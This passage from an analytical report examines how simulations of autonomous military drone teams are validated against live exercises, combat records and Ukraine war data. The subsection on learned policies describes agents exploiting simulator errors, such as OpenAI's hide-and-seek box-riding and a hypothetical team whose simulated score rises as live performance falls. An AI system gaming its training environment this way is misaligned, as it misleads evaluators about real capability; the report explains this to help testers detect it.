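Team B has a slightly better average and a much better median than Team A, but it is wiped out in one mission in 20. Evaluators should report the last two rows next to the average, and preferably plot every run. They should also replay the disasters to see whether they have a common cause. They must set the threshold for a disaster, like any other definition, before the first run.

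Similarly, teams with the same completion rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. A team that completes 80 percent of its missions might always succeed in four fifths of the scenarios and always fail in the rest, or it might have an 80 percent chance in every scenario. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row in a randomly chosen scenario is 80 percent in the first case but only 33 percent in the second. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of several attempts succeed. One of their agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 percent on all five attempts.

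### Uncertain inputs

More runs can't correct a guessed hit probability, so a narrow interval can surround a wrong answer. Evaluators can check for this with a sensitivity analysis, rerunning the scenario with the doubtful inputs raised and lowered.

Changing one input at a time is not enough. The next table uses the square-law example again, in which 11 friendly units fight 10 adversary units to the finish.

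| Damage rates | Friendly losses | Adversary casualties |
|---|---|---|
| As entered | 6.4 | 10 |
| Friendly rate 10% lower | 7.9 | 10 |
| Adversary rate 10% higher | 7.7 | 10 |
| Both changes | 11 | 9 |

The friendly side survives either error alone, but the two together wipe it out. Evaluators should therefore vary all the doubtful inputs together, including the starting layout. The space-filling designs used to choose scenarios work well for this too. *Space Matters* (2018) describes a sensitivity analysis that varied the initial layout in two simulations, with 50 repeats per setting in one and 100 in the other. Without enough repeats, evaluators can mistake chance for the effect of an input.

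Close fights need the most care. In another of Armstrong's examples, adding a seventh ship to one of two equal groups of six raises that group's chance of winning from 19 to 67 percent. A small error in an input could matter as much as that extra ship. Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993), in *Experiments in Variable Resolution Combat Modeling*, point out that defence studies often examine forces that are only just large enough, the case in which outcomes are hardest to predict.

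Evaluators should report the range of results across plausible inputs separately from the interval due to chance, since only the interval shrinks with more runs. They should also report the break-even point. In the square-law example, the friendly side wins only if each of its units is at least 83 percent as effective as an adversary unit. Officials can then ask for evidence that the friendly units are that effective.

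## Checking the simulation against live exercises

Rerunning a simulation with different inputs shows which inputs matter, but not which values are right. Evaluators need evidence from outside the simulator to check those values. Live exercises provide some of it, because real machines have to cross real ground, and the people with them get tired and lose track of things.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

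Armed forces divide this checking into three parts. In verification, analysts check that the software does what its designers specified. In validation, they check how well the simulation matches the real world for one stated use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is good enough for that use.

Hauck and colleagues found that ModSAF looked up the wrong weapon in its table. This was a verification failure, because the table was right and the code misread it. If the code reads the table correctly but the table lists a drone's hit rate as twice its true value, the simulation passes verification and should fail validation.

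Accrediting a simulator for one use does not show that it is fit for another. A simulator that is good enough for estimating a tank company's fuel needs may be useless for estimating a drone team's losses. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, calls for continuous verification, validation and accreditation. This is sensible for autonomous teams because their software may change every few weeks.

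### A validation step by step

How accurate the simulation has to be depends on its stated use. Suppose officials want to know whether an autonomous team would lose fewer machines than the crewed baseline while guarding a river crossing by day. An error that adds the same number of losses to both teams does not affect this comparison. But if the officials also use the simulated losses to decide how many spare machines to order, the error will make them buy too many.

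Evaluators then pick the outputs to check. Detections, shots, hits and movement are worth checking as well as total losses, because errors in the simulation can offset each other and leave the total correct. If simulated sensors detect opponents twice as often as real ones do, and simulated shots are half as likely to hit, the errors cancel out until someone changes the terrain or the weapon.

Evaluators have to set the tolerance, like the definition of a loss, before they collect the data, and they should base it on the decision to be made. If officials would switch to the autonomous team if it lost two fewer machines per mission, a simulation that could be wrong by three is too inaccurate to guide them. One that is wrong by less than one machine can support the decision unless the result is close to that threshold.

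Evaluators need to log what happened in the live exercise as well as what was planned, including problems such as a convoy starting late, a drone failing to launch, or fog coming in at noon. The simulation should then rerun the mission under those conditions. Evaluators should also set aside some live missions that aren't used to tune the simulation, a step missing from Gulosh's study.

Analysts often get this comparison wrong. The simulation passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between live and simulated losses lies inside the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one machine either way, the simulation predicts 5.0 losses, and eight live missions average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The 95 percent interval for the difference is −1.2 to 2.2. Because this includes zero, an analyst could truthfully report "no significant difference". But it also includes 2, which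 is double the tolerance, so these eight missions don't show whether the simulation passes.

If the averages and spread stayed the same, narrowing the interval to between 0 and 1 would take about 64 live missions, which few armies will pay for. Checking individual steps, such as detections and shots, takes far fewer missions because a single mission can contain hundreds of them, although events from the same mission are not fully independent.

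### Live behaviour against default settings

The largest public source of such data is probably the US Army's National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, where thousands of soldiers and hundreds of armoured vehicles fight mock battles while an instrumentation system records them. Cady (2018), in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, a RAND dissertation, turned these records into four measures of behaviour:

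- how likely each weapon system is to hit
- how fast it fires
- how far apart a unit's vehicles spread
- how fast they move

Cady then entered these values into the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS), a US military simulation that represents individual soldiers and vehicles, and compared the results with those from its default values. Most of the defaults came from open literature of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Cady used a company-level scenario and four variations on it, which changed the mission, the enemy and the terrain. Each of the five scenarios ran 30 times with each set of values, for a total of 300 runs.

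The study recorded three outcomes: the exchange ratio, the rate at which each side lost its forces, and the volume of fire. The source of the data had a highly significant effect on all three, in every variation. (Cady's "force exchange ratio" is a fractional exchange ratio under another name.)

That is good evidence that default settings can distort an evaluation, and a reason to ask where a simulator's defaults came from. But a "highly significant" difference is one that chance is unlikely to explain, and it may still be small. By the usual formula, comparing two groups of 150 runs can reliably detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, which may be too small to affect any decision. Evaluators who repeat this kind of test should report how far each outcome moved and whether the better option changed.

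The 300 runs also can't show which data source is right, because they compare JCATS results with other JCATS results. Cady argues that the training centre's data are better because they record what crews actually do. I think this is true for speed and spacing, which a vehicle's position log captures directly.

The argument is weaker for hit probability, because the centre records a hit when a laser beam reaches a sensor. A tank round would pass through a leafy branch that can block the laser. Software also has to work out afterwards which shot caused which hit.

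Cady calls the work a proof of concept, and it covers only armoured and mechanised infantry companies. But the method should suit autonomous teams, since their machines already log their position, speed and actions.

Live tests have to record data that a simulator can use. Cady's example is the Army's cancelled Ground Combat Vehicle. The Army ran a two-week live test to find out whether a vehicle carrying nine soldiers was better than one carrying seven. The nine-soldier vehicle did better on most measures in a survey, but modellers had no way to turn survey answers into inputs. More than a year later, the Congressional Budget Office's simulations and the Army's still produced different results for which vehicle was best, partly because of differing views on what the extra space was worth.

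### A live exercise is also a simulation

Damage in a live exercise is simulated, so someone has to decide who was hit and what happens next, as a programmer does in a constructive simulation.

Combined Resolve 26-07, a US-led exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, shows how much those decisions matter. It ran from 9 April to 10 May 2026 with over 3,600 participants from seven nations (Corregidor, 2026, *Combined Resolve 26-07*). About 3,500 were American, mostly from one armoured brigade, and Ukrainian drone operators supported the opposing force (Gökmen, 2026, *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise*). People flew these drones, so the exercise isn't evidence about how well an autonomous team would fight.

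Most press accounts of the exercise retell a single Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. One of them, *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, explains that observers counted a hit whenever a drone hovered over a vehicle or came close to it. That rule sets the chance of a hit at nearly 1 once a drone arrives. If only half of those approaches would have disabled a vehicle in combat, the exercise counted twice as many losses from drones that reached their targets as combat would have produced.

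The opponent was also deliberately harder than average. Hohenfels has a full-time opposing force that knows the ground, and Preston (2026), in *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center*, describes its job as replicating near-peer adversaries. This is good for training, but it makes the loss count a poor forecast of losses in a typical battle.

Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the exercise, gives a first-hand account in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. His company lost tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles and some of their crews. It defended for the first days of a ten-day event and began attacking on the sixth day. In the second half, the Ukrainians worked alongside the Americans.

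The press accounts describe the US troops as attacking a defended position. That description and Watson's may both be true, since Watson speaks for only one company in a brigade. But an analyst who based a simulation on the press accounts would give Watson's company the wrong mission for the first five days and the wrong opponent for the remaining days.

Watson also writes that the drones disappeared from the sky when his soldiers went after their operators. A simulation that doesn't put the operators on the map would miss this and make the drones look safer to use than they were.

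### What re-entry does to a loss count

Observers declared kills so quickly that some US vehicles had to "re-spawn", as NDTV puts it, and return to the exercise as new units. Exercise staff have good reasons to do this, because soldiers learn little while sitting out, but it means the same vehicle can be counted as lost more than once.

Suppose a force has 100 vehicles, every vehicle in play faces the same constant risk, and a vehicle that is hit returns at once. If each vehicle takes *h* hits on average, there are 100*h* recorded losses. The number of vehicles hit at least once is 100 × (1 − e^(−*h*)), which is also how many the force would have lost without re-entry.

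| Average hits per vehicle | Losses recorded with re-entry | Different vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 70 |
| 2.3 | 230 | 90 |

The two counts are close at first, but the gap grows until the recorded losses exceed the size of the force. A report of "70 percent losses" could describe either the second row or the third, even though the danger per vehicle is about 70 percent higher in the third.

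This correction assumes that a vehicle's risk doesn't depend on how many other vehicles are in the exercise. That is plausible if the drones have trouble finding targets. If they find targets easily and the number of drones limits the hits, each vehicle would be attacked more often when there are fewer of them, and 70 hits without re-entry would remove nearly 70 vehicles. Before correcting the count, evaluators need to know whether the hits were limited by the difficulty of finding targets or by the number of drones.

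Re-entry also distorts the other side's losses, since returned vehicles go on fighting. When 10 friendly units fight 10 equal opponents under the square law, the loss exchange ratio is normally 1. If only the friendly units return, and do so immediately, the friendly side stays at full strength and removes all 10 opponents while recording 5 losses. The ratio rises to 2 even though the units are no better than before.

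If the log identifies each vehicle that leaves and rejoins play, evaluators can report total recorded losses, the number of distinct vehicles lost, and losses per vehicle-hour in play. To validate the simulation, they should give it the same re-entry rule as the exercise and compare the same measures from both. Once the simulation matches the exercise, they can switch the rule off to estimate what would have happened without it.

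Restarting the exercise is cleaner than returning single vehicles because each attempt is a separate run with a fresh force, provided the organisers report every attempt, not only the last. Part of an exercise in Sweden had to start again three times because of a group of 17 Ukrainian soldiers with drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operators completely wrecked NATO drill scenario, Politico reports* (2026).

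### Checking the 70 percent figure

*Combined Resolve 26-07*, by the Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026), cites a report on the Combined Resolve exercise by the brigade's commander and six officers. According to the report, the brigade lost 70 percent of its personnel and equipment in the first 72 hours, and there were more than 750 engagements over ten days. The 70 percent figure is unconfirmed. Watson's account supports the claim of heavy losses but gives no percentage.

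The 70 percent figure seems to cover only part of the brigade, such as the combat units in the training area. Seventy percent of all 3,500 troops would be 2,450 people. If the 750 engagements were spread evenly, about 225 fell in the first three days, and each would have had to remove 11 soldiers, more than the ten or so that a full Bradley carries. The engagements may have come mostly at the start, and the same soldiers may have "died" more than once, but these explanations seem less likely.

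Δημητράτος also reports that losses fell over the next seven days because the brigade changed how it operated. That may well be part of the explanation, but if the ten days are the same ten that Watson describes, the brigade's most dangerous opponents, the Ukrainians, changed sides about halfway through. An evaluator can't separate the two effects using only the totals. That would require the losses for the days after the brigade adapted but before the Ukrainians switched, and there may have been only two or three of those.

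A kill count from a live exercise is more useful for checking a simulation when the number of attempts is also reported. In Konyk (2026), *Nemesis Brigade reveals details of NATO exercises in Estonia*, the deputy commander of a Ukrainian unit reports that it flew nearly 30 bomber-drone missions in three days and scored 14 simulated kills during a May 2025 exercise in Estonia. If each mission could score at most one kill, the rate is about 47 percent, with a Wilson interval of 30 to 64 percent. Simulated kill rates of 35 percent and 60 percent would both be consistent with this result.

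### How a learned policy exploits simulator errors

Validation is harder when the team learned its behaviour in the simulator. A learning algorithm tries far more behaviours than a human crew does and keeps whatever scores well, including behaviours that score well only because of an error in the simulator.

In a 2019 experiment by OpenAI, software agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls, which worked because the simulator let them push a box while standing on it. The developers hadn't planned this, and no real robot could do it. A military team might similarly learn to wait on the exact line where simulated jamming stops, even though real jamming fades gradually.

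Training can exploit a simulator that has no major bugs. Suppose developers have 1,000 versions of a team, and every version would complete 60 percent of its real missions. The simulator misjudges each version by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as often too high as too low, so its scores are right on average. But the developers will choose the version with the highest simulated score, which will be about 76 percent. Training searches in the same way through far more than 1,000 versions.

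A simulator that matches crewed units well may therefore still be badly wrong about a team that trained in it. Evaluators have to compare simulated and live results for the trained team itself, preferably at several stages of training. This invented example shows what to look for:

| Stage of training | Missions completed in simulation | Missions completed live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
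| Middle | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| Late | 90% | 63% | 27 points |

Between the middle and late stages, the simulated score rises by 15 points while live performance gets slightly worse. The team has probably started learning quirks of the simulator instead of how to carry out the mission, and the middle version is the better one to field.

Developers can randomly vary the simulator's uncertain settings during training, which makes it harder for the team to rely on exploiting any one error. Evaluators can also run the finished team in a second, independently built simulator. A sharp drop in performance there is a useful and inexpensive warning. The absence of a drop is less informative, because both simulators may share the same error.

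### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The best-known public test of whether software trained in a simulator works on military hardware followed the AlphaDogfight Trials. In December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put dogfighting software trained by machine learning in control of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its first opponents were simulated. In September 2023, it flew close-range engagements against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

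After the first flights, the programme's manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Over 21 test flights, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA said that they never had to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't say who won.

These flights are good evidence that software trained in simulation can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft under safety rules, which many people doubted beforehand. They reveal little about how much of the software's simulated fighting ability carried over to the real aircraft, because nobody outside the programme can compare the two without the live results. The number of code changes suggests that the transfer took a lot of engineering. Like the AlphaDogfight Trials, the flights tested duels rather than team combat.

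### Mixing live and simulated testing

The first X-62A flights were mixed tests, with a real aircraft and a simulated opponent. The same approach lets an army with four real drones test a team of forty. The four drones fly over a range while a computer sends them the positions of simulated teammates and opponents, and their software responds as if those were real.

DOT&E says live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and that physical ranges have trouble reproducing combat. It expects simulation to relieve only some of these limits. It also reports gaps in test facilities that keep testers from adequately checking how weapons perform and how well they withstand new threats. These limits make validation harder, because if a range can't reproduce a threat, testers have to simulate it and have no live results to check that part of the simulation against.

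Mixed tests are also limited because a simulated vehicle raises no dust, blocks no road and interferes with no radio. If the computer sends the vehicle's position straight to the team's software, the test also bypasses the cameras and other sensors that would normally have to find it. Such a test can reveal a lot about decisions and the workload of human supervisors, but very little about detection. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to assess workload, fatigue and frustration, and only real supervisors can answer them.

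Evaluators can also combine live and simulated results after the tests. Suppose 10,000 simulated missions average 3.0 losses. The evaluators fly 16 live missions, chosen at random from the same range of conditions, and also simulate each one. The live missions average 0.8 more losses than their simulated versions, and these differences have a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Method | Estimated losses per mission | 95 percent interval |
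|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Live missions alone, standard deviation 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 to 5.4 |
| Simulation corrected by the live missions | 3.8 | 3.2 to 4.4 |

The interval from the simulation alone is the narrowest, and it is wrong. The corrected estimate is much more precise than one based only on the live missions, because the simulation accounts for most of the variation between easy and hard missions. But the correction works only if the live missions represent the whole range of conditions. If all 16 took place in good weather, the correction doesn't account for the simulation's errors in fog.

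### Published results from the 2026 exercises

Armies used many drones in their 2026 exercises but have published few numbers useful for evaluating autonomous teams. At Saber Junction in Germany, in August and September, about half of one US airborne brigade's engagements began with contact by a drone, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). A simulation of that brigade should reproduce this share, so it is a useful check on simulated detection. The share doesn't measure autonomy, because it includes contact by drones whether or not a person was flying them.

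DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that soldiers at Project Convergence in California in July judged their drones by capability, reliability and weight. Weight and desert heat are easy to leave out of a simulation, but a drone contributes nothing to the mission if a tired scout leaves it behind.

In *FlyTrap 5.0*, a U.S. Army press briefing on drone trials with British troops, when asked where the gaps were, an officer said she couldn't discuss the performance of individual systems. Armies don't want their adversaries to have such figures. Until they release more, outside researchers will have to validate simulations of autonomous teams mostly against exercises with human pilots.

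## Checking the simulation against combat records

Combat ought to be the best check on a simulation because it is the only setting where the weapon effects, the fear and the opponent's intentions are all real. To rerun a battle, analysts need each side's starting forces, starting positions and losses, along with the order of events. An exercise range records most of this automatically, but it is harder to collect in a war because the people who could report it are busy and some of them are killed.

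Figures for enemy losses are usually the least reliable, because the side that claims to have inflicted the losses also estimates them. The Dupuy Institute once checked US Department of Defense figures that put insurgent deaths at 45,000 in about two years, from a force of around 25,000. The insurgents would have had to replace nearly their whole force every year, so either the death count was too high, the strength estimate was too low, or both. Strength can be just as uncertain in a conventional war. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) cites estimates of Iraqi troops in and around Kuwait in 1991 that range from 183,000 to 547,000. A fractional exchange ratio divides losses by starting strength, so it would be uncertain by a factor of three even if everyone agreed on the losses.

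Each battle also happened only once. If a simulation produces between 2 and 20 friendly losses in most runs, a real battle with 15 losses fits it, but also fits another simulation that produces between 10 and 30.

### Fitting Lanchester's equations to old battles

Analysts have spent decades looking for a Lanchester law that fits real casualty figures. The three basic laws differ in what a side's losses depend on. The table shows how well each fits two Second World War battles. *R*² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted equation reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit.

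| Law | A side's losses depend on | *R*², Iwo Jima | *R*², Kursk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The number of opponents | 0.994 | 0.289 |
| Linear | The number of opponents times its own number | 0.903 | 0.622 |
| Logarithmic | Its own number | 0.941 | 0.535 |

The Iwo Jima figures come from a 2022 analysis that *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* cites. The square law, which J. H. Engel first fitted to this battle in 1954, fits very well, but even the worst law scores 0.90. The data are the daily strength of the US force over 36 days, and strength changes little from one day to the next, so almost any smooth curve will fit. Nobody has a matching daily record for the Japanese, so half of the equations remain unchecked.

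Kursk is a harder test because daily figures exist for both the German and Soviet forces. The Kursk column comes from *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004), which counts only the forces fighting on each day. The linear law fit best but left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

Analysts of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 have reached different conclusions from largely the same records. Early work favoured the linear law. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, a different fitting method and data on air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005) got a much better fit from the square law in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* by adding variables for tactical advantage and for the time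 at which the battle shifted. Extra variables nearly always improve a fit to existing data, so the better fit is weak evidence for the law itself.

Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain the disagreement most convincingly in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. Many versions of the equations fit about equally well, so a small change in the method or in how forces are counted can change which one fits best. None of them fits very well. For the Ardennes, *R*² was around 0.3 when the analysts combined people, tanks, troop carriers and artillery into a single measure of strength, and below 0.1 when they counted only soldiers.

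The Dupuy Institute, which built the data sets for both campaigns, counts nine tests in *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). None of them established the square law, or really the linear one. The institute has a rival model of its own, but outsiders ran eight of the nine tests. The tests may still be unfair to the equations, which assume steady slaughter. *Lanchester combat models* points out that careful record-keeping is unlikely in those conditions, and that good records tend to describe a string of small engagements instead. If so, the law is untested in the conditions it is meant for. The square law is still useful for showing how an exchange ratio can depend on the numbers on each side, but it shouldn't be used to forecast losses.

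In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, which the Dupuy Institute republished in 2017, Trevor Dupuy accepts a model as valid only if, for a number of historical battles, it consistently reproduces who won, how fast each side lost people and how fast the attacker advanced.

The Dupuy Institute later tried its own model on battalion-sized battles from the First World War onwards. It ran each battle assuming both sides were equally effective, used the result to estimate how effective each side had really been, and ran the battle again with that estimate. Only the first run tests the model, because the second uses an estimate derived from the outcome it is supposed to predict. The second would also be a test if the estimate came from other battles by the same armies.

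### Forecasting the 1991 Gulf War

A forecast is a stricter test than a fit to known results, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. In the months before a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, several officials and scholars estimated the likely losses. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects their estimates. The last column of the table divides the forecast casualties by actual US casualties.

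| Forecast | Killed | Killed and wounded | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, as reported in September 1990 | | 20,000–30,000 | 33–49 |
| Barry Posen, November | 1,000 in the lower case | 4,000–10,000 | 7–16 |
| Joshua Epstein, December | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 | 5–26 |
| US Central Command medical staff, December | 7,000 | 20,000 | 33 |
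| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Under 1,000 | | |
| Actual US losses in action | 148 | 615 | 1 |

Mearsheimer's forecast was the only correct one in the table, and he made it by comparing the quality of the two armies, without a combat model. It gave only an upper limit, so it would also have been correct if there had been 900 deaths.

The official models deserve only some of their bad reputation. The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force, and commanders later changed the plan, partly because of those estimates. Nobody foresaw six weeks of bombing before the ground attack. Comparing the early forecasts with what happened therefore tests the planners' assumptions more than the models' equations.

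Epstein told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that "the Iraqis didn't resist", but if a modeller can always blame an input after the event, no result will count against the model. The level of Iraqi resistance also mattered to the forecast's users, because they could not know it in advance.

Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, calls Dupuy's own forecast far more accurate than those of the US Third Army's planners. But the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports that actual casualties fell below the forecast's range, even though that range allowed for an error of 50 percent either way. These assessments can both be right because the official forecasts were so far off.

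### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best-recorded battle of that war took place on 26 February 1991 in a sandstorm. Three troops (company-sized units) of a US armoured cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while the Americans lost one to Iraqi fire and apparently another to friendly fire.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, DARPA and the US Army then reconstructed the battle almost minute by minute. They surveyed the battlefield right after the fighting, collected documents and interviewed participants at length. They built a simulation from this material, showed it to the participants, corrected whatever looked wrong and repeated the process. The resulting record is far better than usual, though nearly all the witnesses were on the winning side.

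Biddle used the reconstruction to ask why the coalition lost so few people. Its death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war, itself a one-sided victory. The usual explanations were better technology or a weak opponent. Biddle argued that the two worked together, because mistakes lead to much heavier losses against advanced weapons than against older ones.

To test this, the battle was simulated in Janus, the army simulation that Benchoff and colleagues also used. The base case included two mistakes the Iraqis actually made: badly prepared positions and no warning of the attack. The other runs changed one or more conditions.

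| Run | Iraqi mistakes | US side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Both | As in the battle | 2 |
| A | Neither | As in the battle | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | As in the battle | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | As in the battle | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| G | Both | Formation strung out | More than 25 |

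Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes, and about 37 more when they make only one. The value of a technology therefore depends on how good the opponent is, which is a concern for any evaluation of an autonomous team against a clumsy simulated opponent.

The base case lost two vehicles and the real battle one, but this is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. If losses occur independently, a single observed loss is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so a simulation that averaged five losses would also have passed this check.

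Biddle also says that the base case greatly overstates the Iraqis' skill, since Janus gives both sides US-quality crews by default. The simulation came close to the actual loss count even though this input was known to be wrong. Perhaps Iraqi gunnery hardly mattered once the surprise was complete, or another error offset this one.

The result of run A is fragile too, because the jump from 2 losses to almost 50 depends partly on how deep the simulated vehicles sit in the ground. The Army did its own runs with better Iraqi positions but assumed a simpler kind of position, and its results looked more like Biddle's runs with only one mistake corrected.

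### The replies to Biddle

Several analysts disagreed in print. Biddle describes their arguments, not very gently, in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology would have been enough alone. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Press held that the Army's M1 tanks were close to invulnerable at Wadi al Batin. Biddle answered that Burqan was mainly a defence, which is easier than attacking prepared positions, and that the Iraqis destroyed four M1s at Wadi al Batin despite shooting badly. Biddle also accused Press of changing the question from why losses were lower than in any comparable war to why the war was one-sided.

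Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle's argument rested almost entirely on a computer analysis of one short battle and neglected air power. Thomas Keaney also put more weight on air power. Biddle replied that the simulation takes up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that the rest draws on the wider war.

In *The Perfect Enemy*, John Mueller offers a rival explanation, that the Iraqi army was much smaller than officials claimed and had very little strategy or tactics. Biddle had already argued that this explanation doesn't fit the Republican Guard, which stayed at its weapons at 73 Easting and counterattacked after dark.

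Biddle's arguments are stronger in most of these exchanges, and the historical evidence that the Guard fought back is strong. But when Biddle cites run A against Press, the argument depends on Janus correctly simulating a battle that never took place. Only the base case can be checked against the real battle. The other seven runs are useful for working out what the theory implies, but they are much weaker as evidence that it is true.

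### The base of sand

Just before the ground war, Davis and Blumenthal (1991), who had built combat models themselves, warned about such problems in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They argued that the Department of Defense was building ever more elaborate combat models on very little knowledge of combat.

They complained partly that the department paid for detailed lists of each side's forces but seldom for research on what happens when they fight. A military organisation might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Detailed models often predicted losses far higher than any in history. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold its front, the answers ran from 15 to 45, and the analysts didn't at first mention the uncertainty.

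Davis and Blumenthal also noticed that raw force ratios don't explain who won past battles, while models that allow for terrain, preparation and training do much better. But some of the values these models need become known only after the battle, so the models can be better at describing a battle than at predicting it.

These concerns date back to at least 1975. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a RAND study from that year that recommended moving talent from building models to "fundamental empirical work".

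The three modellers who replied to The Dupuy Institute in 2018 pointed out that analysts validate the physical parts of a model, such as weapon performance, with data from accredited sources. The institute's *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019) accepts this validation for comparing one weapon with another, but objects that it leaves out the humans. An autonomous team has fewer humans to model, but its opponents and supervisors are still people.

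Hodges (1991) agrees in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that the central combat models are almost entirely unvalidated, and that most always will be, but finds six legitimate uses for such models.

### Ranking options without predicting totals

Many modellers claim that their models can show which of two forces will do better, though few claim to predict how many vehicles a force will lose. *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations* (Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen, 2022) describes comparisons of this kind at Norway's defence research establishment. The idea is reasonable because, if a simulator doubles both forces' losses, the better force still has lower losses.

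Ranking needs a model in which adding strength to a side never makes its result worse. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, showed that even a very simple model can break this rule when a side decides whether to send reinforcements based on the state of the battle. Larger models can break it too.

In an invented example under the square law, an adversary has 10 units in the field and 5 in reserve, and commits the reserve only if it faces 12 or more friendly units. All the units are equally good.

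| Friendly units | Adversary units committed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | The friendly side wins with 4.6 units left |
| 12 | 15 | The adversary wins with 9 units left |

The result changes from a victory to a wipe-out at the twelfth unit. A real opponent might behave like this, so the reversal isn't necessarily a fault. But if the point of reversal moves whenever the evaluators change the threshold, and nobody knows the right threshold, the ranking means very little. Making the threshold random would make the change more gradual, but the evaluators would still have to guess the threshold's range.

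Rankings are also unreliable when the value of each option depends in a different way on an unknown factor. In Biddle's runs, thermal sights and air supremacy were about equally valuable against an opponent that made both mistakes, but differed greatly in value when the opponent made only one. An analyst can't rank the two without assuming how skilled the opponent is.

A simulation can also omit the strengths of one of the options being compared. Davis and Blumenthal give the example of the A-10 attack aircraft, which some officers wanted to retire first and others last. Large simulations didn't settle the matter because most or all of them omitted some of the ways aircraft affect a ground battle. A simulation without jamming would similarly undervalue a team whose main advantage is continuing to work without a radio link.

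A ranking is most convincing when the doubtful assumptions all count against the winning option. If an autonomous team beats the crewed baseline even with pessimistic hit rates and a very capable opponent, the exact values of those assumptions matter less.

### Loss data from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the obvious source of drone data and has produced a vast amount of video. Ukrainian drone units submit footage of their hits to a government system, where reviewers check it and award points that the units can exchange for equipment. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that reviewers had confirmed about 820,000 hits in 2025.

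This is much better evidence than the Vietnam body counts, because each claim has a recording to support it. But it counts hits, and several drones may hit the same vehicle. Misses earn no points, so the total can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

Independent researchers such as the Oryx group list a vehicle as lost only when a photograph or video shows the loss. Their totals are sensible minimums, but they leave out wrecks in places that nobody films.

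Footage on social media is a worse source, because units publish hits more often than misses. Suppose 30 percent of drone flights hit their target, and units publish half of their hits but only one miss in 20. Out of 1,000 flights, viewers see 150 hits and 35 misses, an apparent hit rate of 81 percent.

More careful figures for drone success are far lower. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small drones that a pilot steers through a live video link, failed to reach their targets. They also attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones of all kinds. Drones that usually miss can still cause most of the losses if an army has enough of them.

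One of the few accounts to report success as a share of attempts is by Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak former officer who served in a drone team in Ukraine, in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025. His team hit its intended target on 43 percent of its flights. Including requests it had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming lowered the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. That implies the team declined about 40 to 115 requests for every 100 flights. A simulation that used 43 percent as the chance that a requested attack succeeds would therefore greatly overstate the success rate. Most of the team's flights also went to targets that another weapon had already hit, so adding up successful flights would overstate the number of separate losses.

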